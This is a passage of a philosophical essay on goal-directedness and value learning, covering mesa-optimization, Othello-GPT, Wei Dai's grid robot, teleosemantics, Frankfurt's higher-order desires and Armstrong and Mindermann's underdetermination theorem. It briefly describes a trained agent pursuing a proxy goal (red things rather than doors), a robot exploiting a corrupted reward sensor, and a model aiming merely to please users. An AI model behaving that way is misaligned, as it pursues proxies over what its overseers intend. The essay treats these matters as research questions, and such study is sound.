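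Even so, the planner is a good counterexample to the idea that search is enough. Hubinger and colleagues had assumed that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, though they admitted in a note that search might be neither necessary nor sufficient. Predicting such a system also requires knowing what its scores respond to and how well it foresees the results of its actions. Rajcic and Søgaard go further and argue that accounts based on inner mechanisms also struggle to define which systems are goal-directed, and that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

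### What language models represent

Nobody programs representations or goals into a language model, so researchers have to investigate whether it has them. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) start with representations, for which they collect five conditions from the philosophical literature. An inner state that represents something should carry information about it, affect what the system does and support recognisable reasoning. Its structure should mirror that of the thing it represents, and it should have arisen through some kind of selection. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet all five conditions, though not always neatly.

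Their main example is Othello-GPT, which Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without describing the rules or the board. Li's team then trained a second program, called a probe, to predict from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. But the probe might have extracted the list of moves from the activity and computed the board from that, so the team edited the activity to correspond to a different board. The model's predicted moves changed accordingly.

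Othello-GPT appears to use something like an inner board, but it does not follow that it wants to win. The same board would be as useful to a player who was trying to lose, or to a referee who only checked that moves were legal. A representation of the current state becomes part of a goal only when something else in the system chooses actions for the sake of their outcomes. There is evidence that even the link from board to moves is messy, consisting of thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general principles.

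Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether language models have desires. They cite coding agents as evidence for desires, because these agents break a job into parts, test their work and try something else when a plan fails. But they also note that the user's instructions supply the goal and that small changes in wording can produce very different behaviour. They consider this instability the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires.

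Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two answers. Perhaps each conversation creates a separate agent, so a model playing chess today wants to win and has no interest in the poetry it wrote yesterday. Or perhaps the model has one stable aim in every conversation, such as pleasing the user. Having it play someone who obviously hates losing would help to tell which answer is right, since a model that aims to please might let that person win. Goldstein and Levinstein also expect the question to become easier for those who identify desires with inner states, because researchers have complete access to the inside of a language model.

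### A robot with a flat world

Even if researchers could read every symbol of an agent's stored objective, they might still not know what the agent wants. In a comment under *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, Wei Dai described a robot that behaves like Alexander's but really does choose its actions for their predicted results. It models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells and always predicts that shooting a blue cell will turn that cell another colour. Its utility function counts blue cells as bad. In the simplest version, U = −(number of blue cells). But the world is not a flat grid of coloured cells, so it is unclear what this robot actually wants.

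Other commenters gave incompatible answers. One thought the robot wants less blue in its own grid, in which case altering the camera would work as well as firing the laser. Another thought it wants to avoid seeing blue, and that a smarter version would find a mirror and use it to burn out its own camera. A third said it wants to take whichever action leaves the fewest blue cells according to its current model, and that this probably matches no coherent utility function over the real world. Someone else proposed ignoring what the robot believes and asking which real effects of its actions explain why it takes them. If the robot is confused enough, there may be no such effects.

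As Wei Dai described it, the robot would not burn out its camera. Its grid contains no camera, so it cannot consider a plan that involves one. Using the mirror would take a successor with a better model of the world. Whoever builds that successor has to decide what a blue cell corresponds to in a world of objects, light and lenses, and nothing in the old robot favours one answer over another. If a blue cell corresponds to a blue object, the successor will ignore the hologram. If it corresponds to a patch of blue light, the successor will shoot the projector. If it corresponds to a blue pixel in the camera image, the successor may well look for a mirror.

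The robot's objective is therefore an exact formula, but the formula doesn't fully determine what the robot wants in the world. Some answers can still be ruled out, since no sensible translation would make the robot want to fill the world with blue. One commenter called the question moot because the robot would never agree to have its utility function converted. That may be true of the robot, but a value learner has to do this kind of conversion for people, whose picture of the world may be cruder than the learner's.

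### Flies, black dots and what a state is for

Philosophers have met the same problem in explaining what makes an animal's inner state about one thing and not another. The state cannot simply be about whatever causes it, because then it could never be mistaken. On that view, if crumpled paper made someone think "cat", the thought would be about paper as well as cats, and would be correct.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes a family of theories in which an inner state's content depends on its function, and its function depends on its history. A pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin even when it is too damaged to do so, because natural selection favoured such glands for secreting it. Similarly, an inner state might have the function of responding to flies even when a pellet triggers it. On these theories, the response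 to the pellet is an error.

Fodor objected to this idea with the example of a frog that eats just as well by aiming at black dots as by aiming at flies. In *Against Darwinism*, he distinguishes selecting something from selecting for something. If the black dots around a pond are all flies, then a process that selects frogs that catch flies also selects frogs that catch black dots. Saying that it selected them for catching flies implies that it would not have favoured them in a pond where most of the dots were pellets, but the frogs' ancestors never lived in such a pond.

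Fodor contrasts this with a grandmother who breeds zinnias for market. The zinnias that fetch the best prices happen to have elaborate roots, but she is selecting for price rather than roots because price is what she has in mind. She would therefore keep short-rooted zinnias if buyers began to prefer them. Fodor assumes that creatures' intentions have definite objects, and since natural selection has nothing in mind, he concludes that it cannot be what makes those objects definite.

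The philosopher Ruth Millikan thought that evolutionary history could still settle what a state represents, if one looks at the part of the animal that uses the state. In a frog, the state guides the system that catches prey. That system helped ancestral frogs survive only when there was food where they snapped, not just a black dot. Millikan concluded that the state means "frog food". Karen Neander looked instead at what the state has the function of responding to. Toads evolved perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects, which made them better at hunting flies. On her theory, the states represent small, dark, moving objects.

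When a pellet rolls past and the animal snaps at it, Millikan's theory implies that the animal has misperceived the pellet as food, while Neander's implies that it has correctly perceived a small, dark, moving object and been unlucky. Millikan and Neander could agree on every fact about the animal and its ancestors and still disagree about whether it misperceived the pellet.

The philosopher Paul Pietroski invented a creature, the kimu, to show that Millikan's theory can have odd implications. Kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them an inner state that red things trigger. They enjoy the sensation, so each morning they climb the nearest hill to see the sunrise or some flowers. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because the climbers escape them. Millikan's theory implies that the state means "no snorf here" and that the kimu don't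 represent red at all. Pietroski pointed out that if someone planted a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would eagerly go to it. Millikan accepted the implication. But we would predict a kimu's movements better by supposing that it likes red.

Philosophers have kept proposing solutions. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists more than a dozen and reports a consensus that none is convincing. In a comment on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Frances Egan agreed that neither selection nor carrying information is enough to give mental states the fine-grained contents people assume they have.

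### Does Alexander's robot have its builders' purpose?

The builders of Alexander's robot had a purpose in mind, as the grandmother does. If the Department of Homeland Security chose the blue detector to find terrorists in blue uniforms, then there is a fact about what it chose the detector for, and the robot fails by that standard when it shoots at a hologram. But Alexander thought the goal belonged to the Department and became a "lost purpose" once someone turned it into code.

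The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reason to side with him. Theories like Millikan's are meant to explain how a state can be about anything at all, so they would be circular if the functions they rely on came from a designer's intentions. The robot may have a purpose from its designer, as a bottle cap does, without having a goal of its own.

A borrowed purpose also doesn't help predict what the robot will do. The robot fires at the hologram because of how its detector works now, regardless of what anyone once wanted from it. An identical robot built for a hospital would fire at the same things, just as Dennett's drinks machine worked the same way in Panama. Selection theorists generally accept that something similar is true of minds, and that two physically identical creatures could differ in what their thoughts refer to. A goal realist should find this awkward, because they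 introduced goals to explain behaviour.

The awkwardness is more serious with trained AIs. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training resembles natural selection closely enough to give a model's inner states functions, since it keeps the settings that reduce error. The agent described earlier learned its mazes when every door was red. Its trainers had doors in mind and rewarded it for reaching them, so on one reading of its history it has a state whose function is to guide it to doors. When it passes a blue door on its way to a red bucket, that state has malfunctioned. Hubinger and colleagues would say that nothing has malfunctioned and that the agent wants red things, which is the danger they warned about. Their warning makes sense only if a system's goal can differ from what its training favoured, and a selection theory makes it hard to say that the two differ.

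The same conflict arises over human desires. David Papineau, who developed his theory at about the same time as Millikan, held that the content of a desire is the effect that selection favoured it for producing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a person may want sex and not babies, although selection may have favoured the desire because it led to babies. Its other example is the desire to dance around a magnolia tree under bright stars while wearing carrots for horns. Probably nobody has had this desire, so selection could not have favoured it. Papineau could reply that a new desire gets its content from the familiar concepts that make it up, but he would then need to explain why older desires don't get theirs in the same way.

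Hubinger and colleagues used people who decide not to have children as a possible example of a stored objective that differs from evolution's. This seems the more natural description, since such people are hardly mistaken about what they want. But it doesn't explain what determines the content of their objective, and Wei Dai's robot example shows that storing an objective may not be enough. One commenter replied to Wei Dai that nobody need care what the robot actually wants, since the robot doesn't care either. People, however, do care what they want, and they can be asked about it.

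## The view that human values come from self-reflection

In the comments on *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, steven0461 told Wei Dai that nobody need care what his robot wants, but argued that people care what they "actually want" because they have "additional structure that this robot lacks." When people's behaviour leaves it unclear what they want, someone can consult that structure, whereas the robot with the flat grid contains nothing that could give an answer. If the world turned out to be nothing like it had seemed, steven0461 would offer a few guesses and ask to let a smarter version of themselves decide.

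steven0461 also rejected the idea that people are irrational when what they say they want differs from what they seem to be trying to do. A person's habits might fit a robot with some particular utility function fairly well, but that gives the person no reason to keep serving the function after deciding against it.

Wei Dai summarized the view as "our 'actual values' come from our being philosophers, not our being consequentialists." A consequentialist here is anything that picks its actions for their predicted results. The grid robot does that, but what it wants is still unclear, so something else would have to make human wants definite. Wei Dai suggested people's ability to think about what they should want.

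Years later, a commenter on Steiner's post quoted both remarks to argue against comparing people to thermostats. The commenter argued that the comparison leaves out introspection, which gives people a way of knowing their own desires that outside observers lack. The commenter added that a good model of people's desires would then have to include a model of their introspection, which makes the value learner's job much harder.

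The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The thermostat and Alexander's original robot cannot consider what they want.
2. People can, and their answers sometimes change what they do.
3. Where a person's behaviour fits several accounts of what they want, their own considered answer settles which account is right.
4. So people can have determinate wants where the thermostat has none, and an AI that models people without their reflection will miss what makes those wants determinate.

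Nearly all the dispute is about premise 3, which could be true in two ways. A considered answer might settle the question by reporting a fact that was already there, in which case the answer could be mistaken. Or it might settle the question by deciding it, as parents decide their baby's name, in which case the answer could hardly be mistaken.

### Finding out what one values

The control theorist who argued with Alexander thought that reflection makes people aware of goals they would have anyway. A person has a goal and is also aware of having it, the commenter wrote, whereas the robot "merely has it". This awareness lets people ask whether they are going about things the right way and change course.

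The way people ordinarily talk fits this view. Someone might say that they thought they wanted to be a lawyer but found it dull, or that they spent years chasing promotion more because of a social script than because of their own values. John Wentworth and David Lorell took such remarks almost literally. They proposed that the brain has beliefs about a person's values and revises them based on evidence, as it does its other beliefs. In their account, the evidence is reward, meaning the body's rough signals that something is good or bad, such as a pleasant taste or disgust.

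Their example is a diner trying escamoles for the first time. The dish tastes good, so the diner concludes that escamoles are worth having. Then someone mentions that they are ant larvae, and the diner feels disgusted and lowers the estimate of their value. Someone else says that they are very healthy, which raises the estimate without any pleasant feeling, because the diner already believes that health is valuable. Finally, the diner reflects that most people recoil from eating insects whatever their values, so the disgust is weak evidence about what this diner values, and raises the estimate a little.

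That last step is a standard inference in probability called explaining away. Suppose it rains on one night in five, a sprinkler on a random timer runs on three nights in ten, and either will wet the path. Someone who finds the path wet should put the chance of rain at about 45 per cent. If she then learns that the sprinkler ran, the chance falls back to 20 per cent, because the sprinkler would have wet the path whether or not it rained. In the same way, a man who enjoys hurting people, and knows he was born with this response, can treat his enjoyment as poor evidence that he values hurting them.

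Wentworth and Lorell thought this helped explain how people get from facts to values. Nobody can deduce how the world should be from how it is, but people treat a reward, which is a fact, as evidence of how the world should be.

One commenter found this whole view strange, arguing that someone who tries a thing with high hopes and is disappointed has learned about the thing, not about their own values. The commenter also said that a teenager who later finds an old ideal embarrassing has come to hold different values, and compared this to maturing wine, which is not turning into what it always was. If a person tries escamoles and likes them, the commenter thought that asking whether they had always liked them made no more sense than asking about the sound of a falling tree that nobody hears.

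The objection is convincing for most disappointments. A woman who takes up sailing for the excitement and finds it cold and slow has learned what sailing is like, but she wants excitement as much as before. The objection is less convincing for the man who chased promotions, since he already knew what they were like. His values may have changed, or he may have had good evidence all along that promotions never made him happy and failed to draw the conclusion.

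Another commenter offered a compromise. Before tasting escamoles for the first time, the diner has no attitude to them in particular, but may already have a way of forming likes and dislikes that would lead to liking them in nearly any normal circumstances. That would be a fact about the diner today, so it could be discovered. It would settle what the diner values only if the process produced the same result however it unfolded.

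Wentworth and Lorell claimed less than their language suggests. They held that people reason as though they had values to learn about, but left open whether such values exist. They compared values to an apple in a computer-generated video. The apple isn't real, but viewers can still learn about it and predict that a spot on its skin will stay where it is. If half the picture turns blue, they blame the television rather than conclude that the apple has changed.

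A critic replied that without a real apple, nothing makes that verdict correct. Someone who stops enjoying singing while ill can say either that the illness is interfering with the signal or that they value singing only when they are well. The critic's harder case was a machine that would give people wonderful experiences in place of their real lives. The thought horrifies some people, while others would plug themselves in as long as they forgot doing so. Each side can dismiss the other's reaction as interference, and no further evidence would show which is right.

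Wentworth answered that good models often contain quantities that the data cannot fully determine. In a simple model of a gas, the speeds of the particles depend on the temperature, but someone who knew every speed exactly would still be slightly unsure of the temperature. The example is correct, but it makes the problem look smaller than it is, because the uncertainty shrinks as the number of particles grows. With N particles, it is a fraction of about √(2/(3N)) of the temperature, which is 1 per cent for seven thousand particles and about three parts in a trillion for the number in three litres of air. The disagreement about the experience machine doesn't shrink like this as people collect more experiences. If values are like the apple on the screen, a person's considered answer may be a sensible estimate and still not settle what they value.

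### Wanting to want something

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave reflection a larger role. He argued in 1971 that people differ from other animals in the structure of their will, and lecture notes from Pomona College set out his terms. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a person's will is whichever first-order desire moves them to act. A second-order desire is a desire to have some first-order desire. For example, a doctor who treats addicts might want to feel their craving for a drug, to understand them, without wanting to act on it. The doctor has a second-order desire but not a second-order volition, Frankfurt's term for wanting a particular desire to be one's will.

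He thought that second-order volitions are what make someone a person. A creature that has desires but does not care which of them moves it is a "wanton". He counted all nonhuman animals, young children and some adults as wantons. A wanton can still reason well about how to get what it wants. Wei Dai's grid robot would be a wanton at best.

Frankfurt's main example compares two drug addicts who both take the drug. One hates his addiction and wants to act on his desire to stay clean, but never does. The other may also have conflicting desires, but he has never considered the matter and has no preference about which one he acts on. Only the unwilling addict can meaningfully say that the force that makes him take the drug is not his own.

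This lets the reflective view answer Steiner's heroin example. Frankfurt could agree that the drug would make Steiner behave as if he wanted more of it. The craving would be one of Steiner's desires, but if he wanted some other desire to move him, the craving would not be his in the sense that matters to this view. Even if the chemical description predicts what he does next, it leaves out which desire he wants to act on.

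It is hard to say why the higher desire should have this authority. One problem, raised in the Pomona notes, is that there could be third-order and fourth-order volitions as well, so why should anyone stop at the second order? The philosopher Gary Watson argued in 1975, in a passage that Peeters quotes in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, that a person might be as wanton about their higher-order volitions as the second addict is about his cravings. He asked what, then, gives those volitions any special relation to the person. Frankfurt's first answer was that a person can commit themselves decisively to one of their desires. Watson replied that this arbitrarily forbids the climb to higher orders. Frankfurt later conceded that his account of commitment had been "terribly obscure".

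A higher-order desire can also seem not to be a person's own. Suppose a man whose parents taught him that dancing is sinful loves to dance but wishes he didn't. In Frankfurt's terms, his wish to be rid of the desire reflects what he really wants, yet many people would say that he is most himself when he dances. To decide the case, we would want to know how he came to have the wish and whether he would keep it if he thought about it, and we can't learn either from the order of his desires.

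### Reading a goal into one's own past

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *Do humans derive values from fictitious imputed coherence?* offers a possible account of where such higher wishes come from. It suggests that people get many of their values by treating their own past behaviour as the work of an agent with a purpose. A newborn turns away from pain, cries when hungry and looks longer at faces than at other things, all without any plan. Later the child in effect asks what purpose a single coherent agent would have had in behaving this way, adopts the answer as a goal and pursues it more consistently than before. The child then repeats the process with the new behaviour. Children also derive goals in this way from the behaviour of parents and leaders.

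Fear of death shows how self-reflection could produce a value. Evolution could not build the concept of death into a baby's brain, but it could make the baby avoid pain, injury, illness and being alone. A person who later reflects on this behaviour may see that death is an extreme version of everything they have avoided, and conclude that they want to stay alive. People who have agreed to put a small sign on their lawn are also much more likely to accept a big, ugly one with the same message. In Benson-Tilsen's similar account, they see that they have already acted for the cause and infer that it matters to them.

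Benson-Tilsen admits that the idea fits the evidence only loosely. Doing something good sometimes makes people more willing to do something bad, as if they had earned a licence. Infants take a special interest in snakes without clearly fearing them, while perhaps 40 per cent of adults say they are afraid of them. The adults might have interpreted their early interest as a sign of danger, but it is unclear why they didn't interpret it as a sign that snakes are good to eat. Infants also stare at faces, and few people grow up afraid of those. The hypothesis does predict that an adopted value should keep guiding people when nobody is watching, which distinguishes it from the suspicion that people only pretend to have values to impress others.

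Alexander's robot does half of what the hypothesis describes, because its side module infers from the laser's behaviour that the robot's goal is to eliminate blue, but cannot act on that goal. If someone gave the module control of the laser, it might start shooting the projector instead of the hologram. The robot's past behaviour fits "destroy blue things" and "fire at whatever looks blue" equally well, and nothing in its original program supports one reading over the other. But whichever reading the module adopted would become the robot's goal.

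A goal that was indeterminate can therefore become determinate. But the hypothesis doesn't say how people choose among the readings of their past that fit. Benson-Tilsen quotes Sam Eisenstat as saying that "interpretation needs a criterion". If the criterion is itself something a person cares about, such as having a story their parents would approve of, then at least one of their values did not come from reading their past.

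### A program that infers its own goal

*Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own* (Botelho, Nunes et al., 2015) describes a working software agent with three parts. The executor carries out a fixed task and has no representation of any goal. The observer receives everything the executor senses and does. The adopter can use what the observer learns to change the agent's behaviour.

They tried it on a toy world of three blocks, A, B and C, and four places on a table, which allow 120 starting arrangements. The executor started from each arrangement and built a stack with A on B and B on C, anywhere on the table. If Fᵢ is the set of changeable facts that were true at the end of run i, the observer inferred that the goal was F₁ ∩ F₂ ∩ … ∩ F₁₂₀, the facts that were true at the end of every run. The stack's position varied between runs, so the inferred goal did not include it. The three remaining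 facts were that A was on B, B was on C, and nothing was on top of A.

Nobody had programmed the executor to keep the top of block A clear. It was clear at the end because there were only three blocks, and none was left to put on it. Botelho and colleagues acknowledged that the clear top might be a by-product rather than a goal. They had ideas for experiments to distinguish the two, but had not yet solved the problem.

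The mistake makes no difference while there are three blocks. But suppose the agent adopts all three conditions and someone puts a fourth block on A. The agent would take it off, whereas one that wanted only the stack would leave it there. The agent would now be working to bring about a condition that held only by accident in the training runs. This would be an error by the standards of the executor's task, but it would no longer make sense to tell the agent that it didn't really want A clear.

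Botelho and colleagues argue that things can matter to a system from its own point of view only if it sees itself as having goals. They consider it unimportant whether the system really had goals before it began to observe itself, and they agree that a thermostat only looks as if it has a goal. In their account, an agent can see itself as having goals without adopting them, in which case it understands its behaviour in a new way but goes on behaving as before. They also built an agent that adopted the goals it had found, using a planning algorithm to pursue them. Their method infers the goal from the final states of tasks, so it works only on tasks that finish and would find no goal in the record of a thermostat, whose task never does.

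### The robot that gives a speech

A third commenter in the 2011 exchange attacked the idea that one can simply ask an agent what it wants. The commenter imagined Wei Dai's robot being able to answer when asked who should decide what it wants. The robot says a better version of itself should decide, perhaps one that knows more and is nicer to strangers. It admits that this is probably not specific enough and invites the questioner to work out from its source code what it means by "right". Then it "goes right back to zapping blue." In a variant, the robot says it wants to make babies happy and to get grandmother out of a burning building without killing her, but it breaks down when asked to clarify.

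The commenter accepted that asking people might reveal their preferences, but denied that asking would work for agents in general. An observer who believed the robot's speech would credit it with ideals unconnected to anything it does.

A defender of the reflective view can point to premise 2, which requires that a person's answers sometimes change what they do, as the robot's never do. But people also sometimes give answers that don't change what they do, and the unwilling addict is one of them. He differs from the robot in what he would do if things were slightly different. He might cross the road to avoid his dealer, or hand his money to his sister on payday. He would take a pill that ended the craving, whereas the robot would go on scanning for blue even if someone offered it a new program that matched its speech.

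This is a good defence, but goal reductionists can accept it too, because it distinguishes the addict from the robot by what each would do in other situations, which is a difference between their policies. The reflective view then becomes the claim that a person's values show in the parts of their policy where thinking about what they want changes what they do. It also needs a way to tell how much change is enough. For example, a man who has praised honesty all his life but rarely been honest is a harder case than either the addict or the robot.

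### What people's answers leave open

Steiner mostly agreed with the commenter who brought up introspection, but doubted that it would produce what value learning requires. He said introspection is better at producing talk than at producing a utility function over states of the universe. He also objected to the idea that a separate part of the mind does the introspecting. Dividing the mind into parts is another way of modelling it, and there is more than one way to divide it.

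The commenter replied that behaviour is no closer to a utility function than talk is, so learning from what people say they would do should not be much harder than learning from what they do. Steiner hoped this was right, and thought a learner would need a model of speech and action together, with some extra parts he did not yet understand.

Steiner is right that nobody can recite their utility function. A householder can say that she wants both floors warm, but may have no idea how many degrees upstairs she would give up for one more downstairs. If she could compare enough gambles between pairs of temperatures, and her answers were consistent, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows that numbers could represent her preferences. But many of those comparisons would be new to her, and she might well answer differently on another day. Still, when she says that she would want any blocked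 vents cleared, she rules out the account on which she cares only about the downstairs, which the thermostat can't do, and she rules it out before anyone has blocked a vent. A defender of the reflective view can therefore claim that some questions about a person's wants have answers that their past behaviour doesn't supply, but not that every question has an answer.

How far to trust such answers depends on how well people know themselves, which psychologists have tested. The objection to Steiner's orb would stand even if people reported their thoughts perfectly. If a passing wish counts as part of the person's reflection under one way of dividing a mind, but as one of the urges they are reflecting on under another, the two divisions may lead to different conclusions about what the person values.

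### More than one place to end up

Reflection may also lead people to different values. One participant in the 2011 exchange argued that if values come from philosophy, they should vary enormously, because people's philosophical intuitions differ far more than their basic desires do.

Wei Dai was prepared to accept something like this. In another discussion that summer, he wrote that he gets bored, and sometimes wishes he didn't so easily, but could see no clear reason to want a future in which people still do. He also disliked the idea of a life in which everything is easy, but he suspected that this came from wanting to look like someone who enjoys a challenge, and he did not want to base a value on that. As he saw it, people begin with behaviour and intuitions and need a reason to turn any of these into a value, and they might not find one for much of what they now seem to care about.

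Another participant would have started by protecting complicated values, such as boredom and sympathy, from simplification, and noted that the two of them could then end up with very different values. Wei Dai agreed, and thought this could happen through thinking alone, without anyone altering their brain. Someone else expected much of the complexity to survive because many desires are self-protecting: people who love their families want to go on loving them. The reply was that many beliefs are self-protecting too, which is little reason to keep them.

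The reflective view allows two people to have definite values that differ, but it has more trouble if one person's reflection could lead to either of two opposite values. Suppose Wei Dai could have been persuaded to keep boredom if he had met the other participant first. Then there was no fact about whether he valued it before he reflected, because his way of forming values, which was supposed to determine what he could report, would have led to either answer. There may well be a fact once he has made up his mind, but his reflection and whoever prompted it will have helped to create that fact. An interviewer who asks why he would keep boredom and one who asks why he would give it up could get opposite answers, even if both record exactly what he said.

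## Can behaviour alone show what an agent wants?

Two interviewers might get opposite answers from the same person, but an AI with enough data could learn what the person would say to each of them and what the person would do afterwards. All of this is part of the person's policy. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an AI could infer about someone's wants if it already knew their whole policy and so had nothing more to learn from watching them. They proved that the policy alone would not rule out any reward function.

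### Splitting a policy in two

Their argument separates what a person wants from how they pursue it. A planner p turns a reward function R into a policy p(R), which is how someone who plans that way would behave if R were what they wanted. The planner includes everything between wanting and doing, such as foresight, forgetfulness and overconfidence. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. When the man takes anchovies off the shelf, his behaviour is compatible with a reward function that favours anchovies and a planner that reads labels correctly, but also with a reward function that favours tuna and a planner that misreads them.

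The theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives.

The thermostat makes this concrete. If we call its two states cold and warm, its policy is to switch on when cold and off when warm. Here are three pairs that produce this policy:

| Planner | Cold, on | Cold, off | Warm, on | Warm, off |
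|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Indifferent: ignores the rewards and follows the policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the thermostat wants to do exactly what it does, and always succeeds. In the second, it wants to avoid what it does, and picks the worst option every time. In the third, it wants nothing. The indifferent planner would run the furnace the same way even if the reward were 1,000 for every cold hour. The behaviour also fits the ordinary explanation, that the thermostat wants a warm house and is fairly good at getting one, and the explanation that it wants a cold house and gets every decision wrong. All of these explanations predict the same switching, so no record of the switch could be evidence against any of them.

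### Ambiguities that do less damage

Researchers already knew that behaviour leaves rewards uncertain, but they had mostly studied less troublesome kinds of uncertainty. For example, behaviour doesn't determine the scale of the rewards, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem also leaves open. Multiplying all the thermostat's rewards by 10 and adding 3 doesn't change which actions are best.

Behaviour can also be ambiguous because we have watched an agent in too few environments. Suppose a commuter takes the number 12 bus to work every day. She may want to get to work, or she may like riding the number 12. If the company reroutes the bus, what she does next should show which. The difference matters a great deal for a machine that has to act in new conditions. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment by Fu and colleagues with a simulated four-legged robot. When the researchers disabled two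 of the robot's legs, the version trained to imitate an expert's movements failed completely, but the version trained on a reward that did not depend on how its body worked found a new way to crawl.

When varied environments are scarce, economists often fix the value of one option instead. Rawat and Rust give the example of people who read serial fiction and can stop at any time. If the researcher assumes that stopping is always worth zero, they can work out how much readers value the next episode itself, separately from their hopes for later ones. The estimates will be wrong if stopping at a cliffhanger feels worse than stopping elsewhere, but the assumption is at least clear.

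These solutions work only if people choose rationally, perhaps with some random noise. Suppose the number 12 now goes to a shopping centre and the commuter takes it anyway. She may like the number 12, or she may want to get to work and have missed the notice at the stop. We could watch her on a hundred more routes, but some quirk of planning could explain each new observation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this ambiguity can remain even with a complete record of what she would do on every route.

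### What a wrong guess could cost

An AI that can't tell what someone wants can't always avoid a large loss by playing safe. Suppose it controls the heating in a house for ten days, and the owner gets 1 point either for each warm day or for each cold day. If the AI keeps the house warm throughout, the owner gets 10 points or none. If it alternates, the owner gets 5 either way. Regret is the gap between the best possible score and the actual one, so the worst regret is 10 if the AI keeps to one temperature and 5 if it alternates. No strategy can guarantee a regret below 5. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) illustrates a similar theorem with the same kind of two-state world, where alternating loses half of the attainable value.

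*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the general proof. It compares any reward function R, with values between 0 and 1, to its opposite, 1 − R. If the AI's policy earns G under R over t days, it earns t − G under 1 − R. If the most and least any policy could earn under R are M and m, the best policy under 1 − R earns t − m. The AI's regret, which is how much less it earns than the best policy, is therefore M − G under R and G − m under 1 − R. These add up to M − m, so at least one of them is half of M − m or more. When R is the reward function with the widest gap between M and m, that gap is the largest regret any policy could have. So whatever policy the AI follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest possible.

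Everitt and colleagues considered a robot whose reward signal may be faulty. In one of their examples, standing in the shower short-circuits the robot's sensor, so the robot receives the maximum reward. If any fault is possible, the robot can't tell whether the reward for showering or the reward for baking cakes is false. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly treated a person's biased behaviour as a corrupted signal of what the person wants.

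The bound is less alarming than it may sound, because it describes the worst case among all reward functions, including one that favours frozen pipes, for an AI that has no grounds for thinking any of them unlikely. Everitt and colleagues said the result was not surprising. An AI with good grounds for thinking that people dislike frozen pipes could do much better, but it would have to get those grounds from somewhere.

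### Would the simplest explanation be the right one?

Scientists also face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this preference is not enough to infer what an agent wants from its behaviour. They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. A learner that favours this kind of simplicity typically halves an explanation's weight for each extra bit of program.

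The three explanations in the table are silly, but their equivalents for a person need programs at most slightly longer than the shortest program for any compatible pair, however complicated the person is. That shortest program specifies a planner and a reward, and running the planner on the reward gives the person's policy. Adding a few instructions to ignore the reward and return this policy produces the indifferent pair. Adding different instructions, to assign a reward of 1 for following this policy and 0 for anything else, then take the action with the highest reward, produces the greedy pair. Reversing the signs gives the anti-greedy pair.

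Opposite reward functions can also explain the same behaviour. If p is a planner, let −p be the planner that, given any reward function, does what p would do given the negative of that function. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R), so if p and R together explain the person's behaviour, −p and −R explain it too. The second explanation needs only two extra minus signs. An AI that settled on it would conclude that the person wants the reverse of what they actually want and is very bad at getting it, and might then try to help them get it.

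All this depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the symbol 0 stands for the correct account of human values and every other account takes a million symbols to write. The simplest explanation would then be the right one, but only because the designer already knew the answer. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which the steps just described, such as running a planner or flipping two signs, add at most a small number of bits, c. How small c must be is a matter of judgement, and they acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

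Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much. Counting running time as well as length might penalise the greedy pair, which has to consult the policy once for every possible action, but not the indifferent pair, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. Limiting the complexity of the reward function alone still allows the indifferent pair, whose reward is always zero, and limiting the complexity of the planner alone still allows the greedy pair. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three pairs, but a mixture that uses the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in others could still pass. These arguments are sketchier than the main one. The researcher Rohin Shah, introducing a repost of Armstrong's essay on the subject, noted that the proof does not clearly apply to the methods machine-learning engineers use to favour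 simple models, though he thought it suggestive.

### The step that remains a conjecture

The argument so far shows that silly explanations are nearly as simple as the simplest one, but not that they are simpler than the sensible one. Even a small difference in length can matter a lot to a learner that halves an explanation's weight for every extra bit. Suppose the sensible pair were the shortest program for the person's policy. The indifferent pair would then contain that program plus some extra code, and 20 bits of extra code would make it about a million times less likely.

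Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible pair is much longer than the minimum. One of their reasons is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule that gets from behaviour to preferences and have not found one. Another is that a sensible account would need a lot of detail. In experiments on anchoring, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair would have to specify the size of that bias for each person and each product.

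Neither reason is strong. Human behaviour is complicated, so even the shortest program for it will be long, and a long explanation may still be the shortest available. Critics have also objected that similar reasoning would undermine physics. An empty starting state and a "law" that lists everything that ever happens would also fit all observations, yet physicists do well by looking for simple laws. The comparison is limited, because a physicist who only wants to predict can use any division into laws and starting conditions that predicts correctly, while a value learner needs the right division between reward and planner, since its task is to keep the reward and discard the planner's mistakes.

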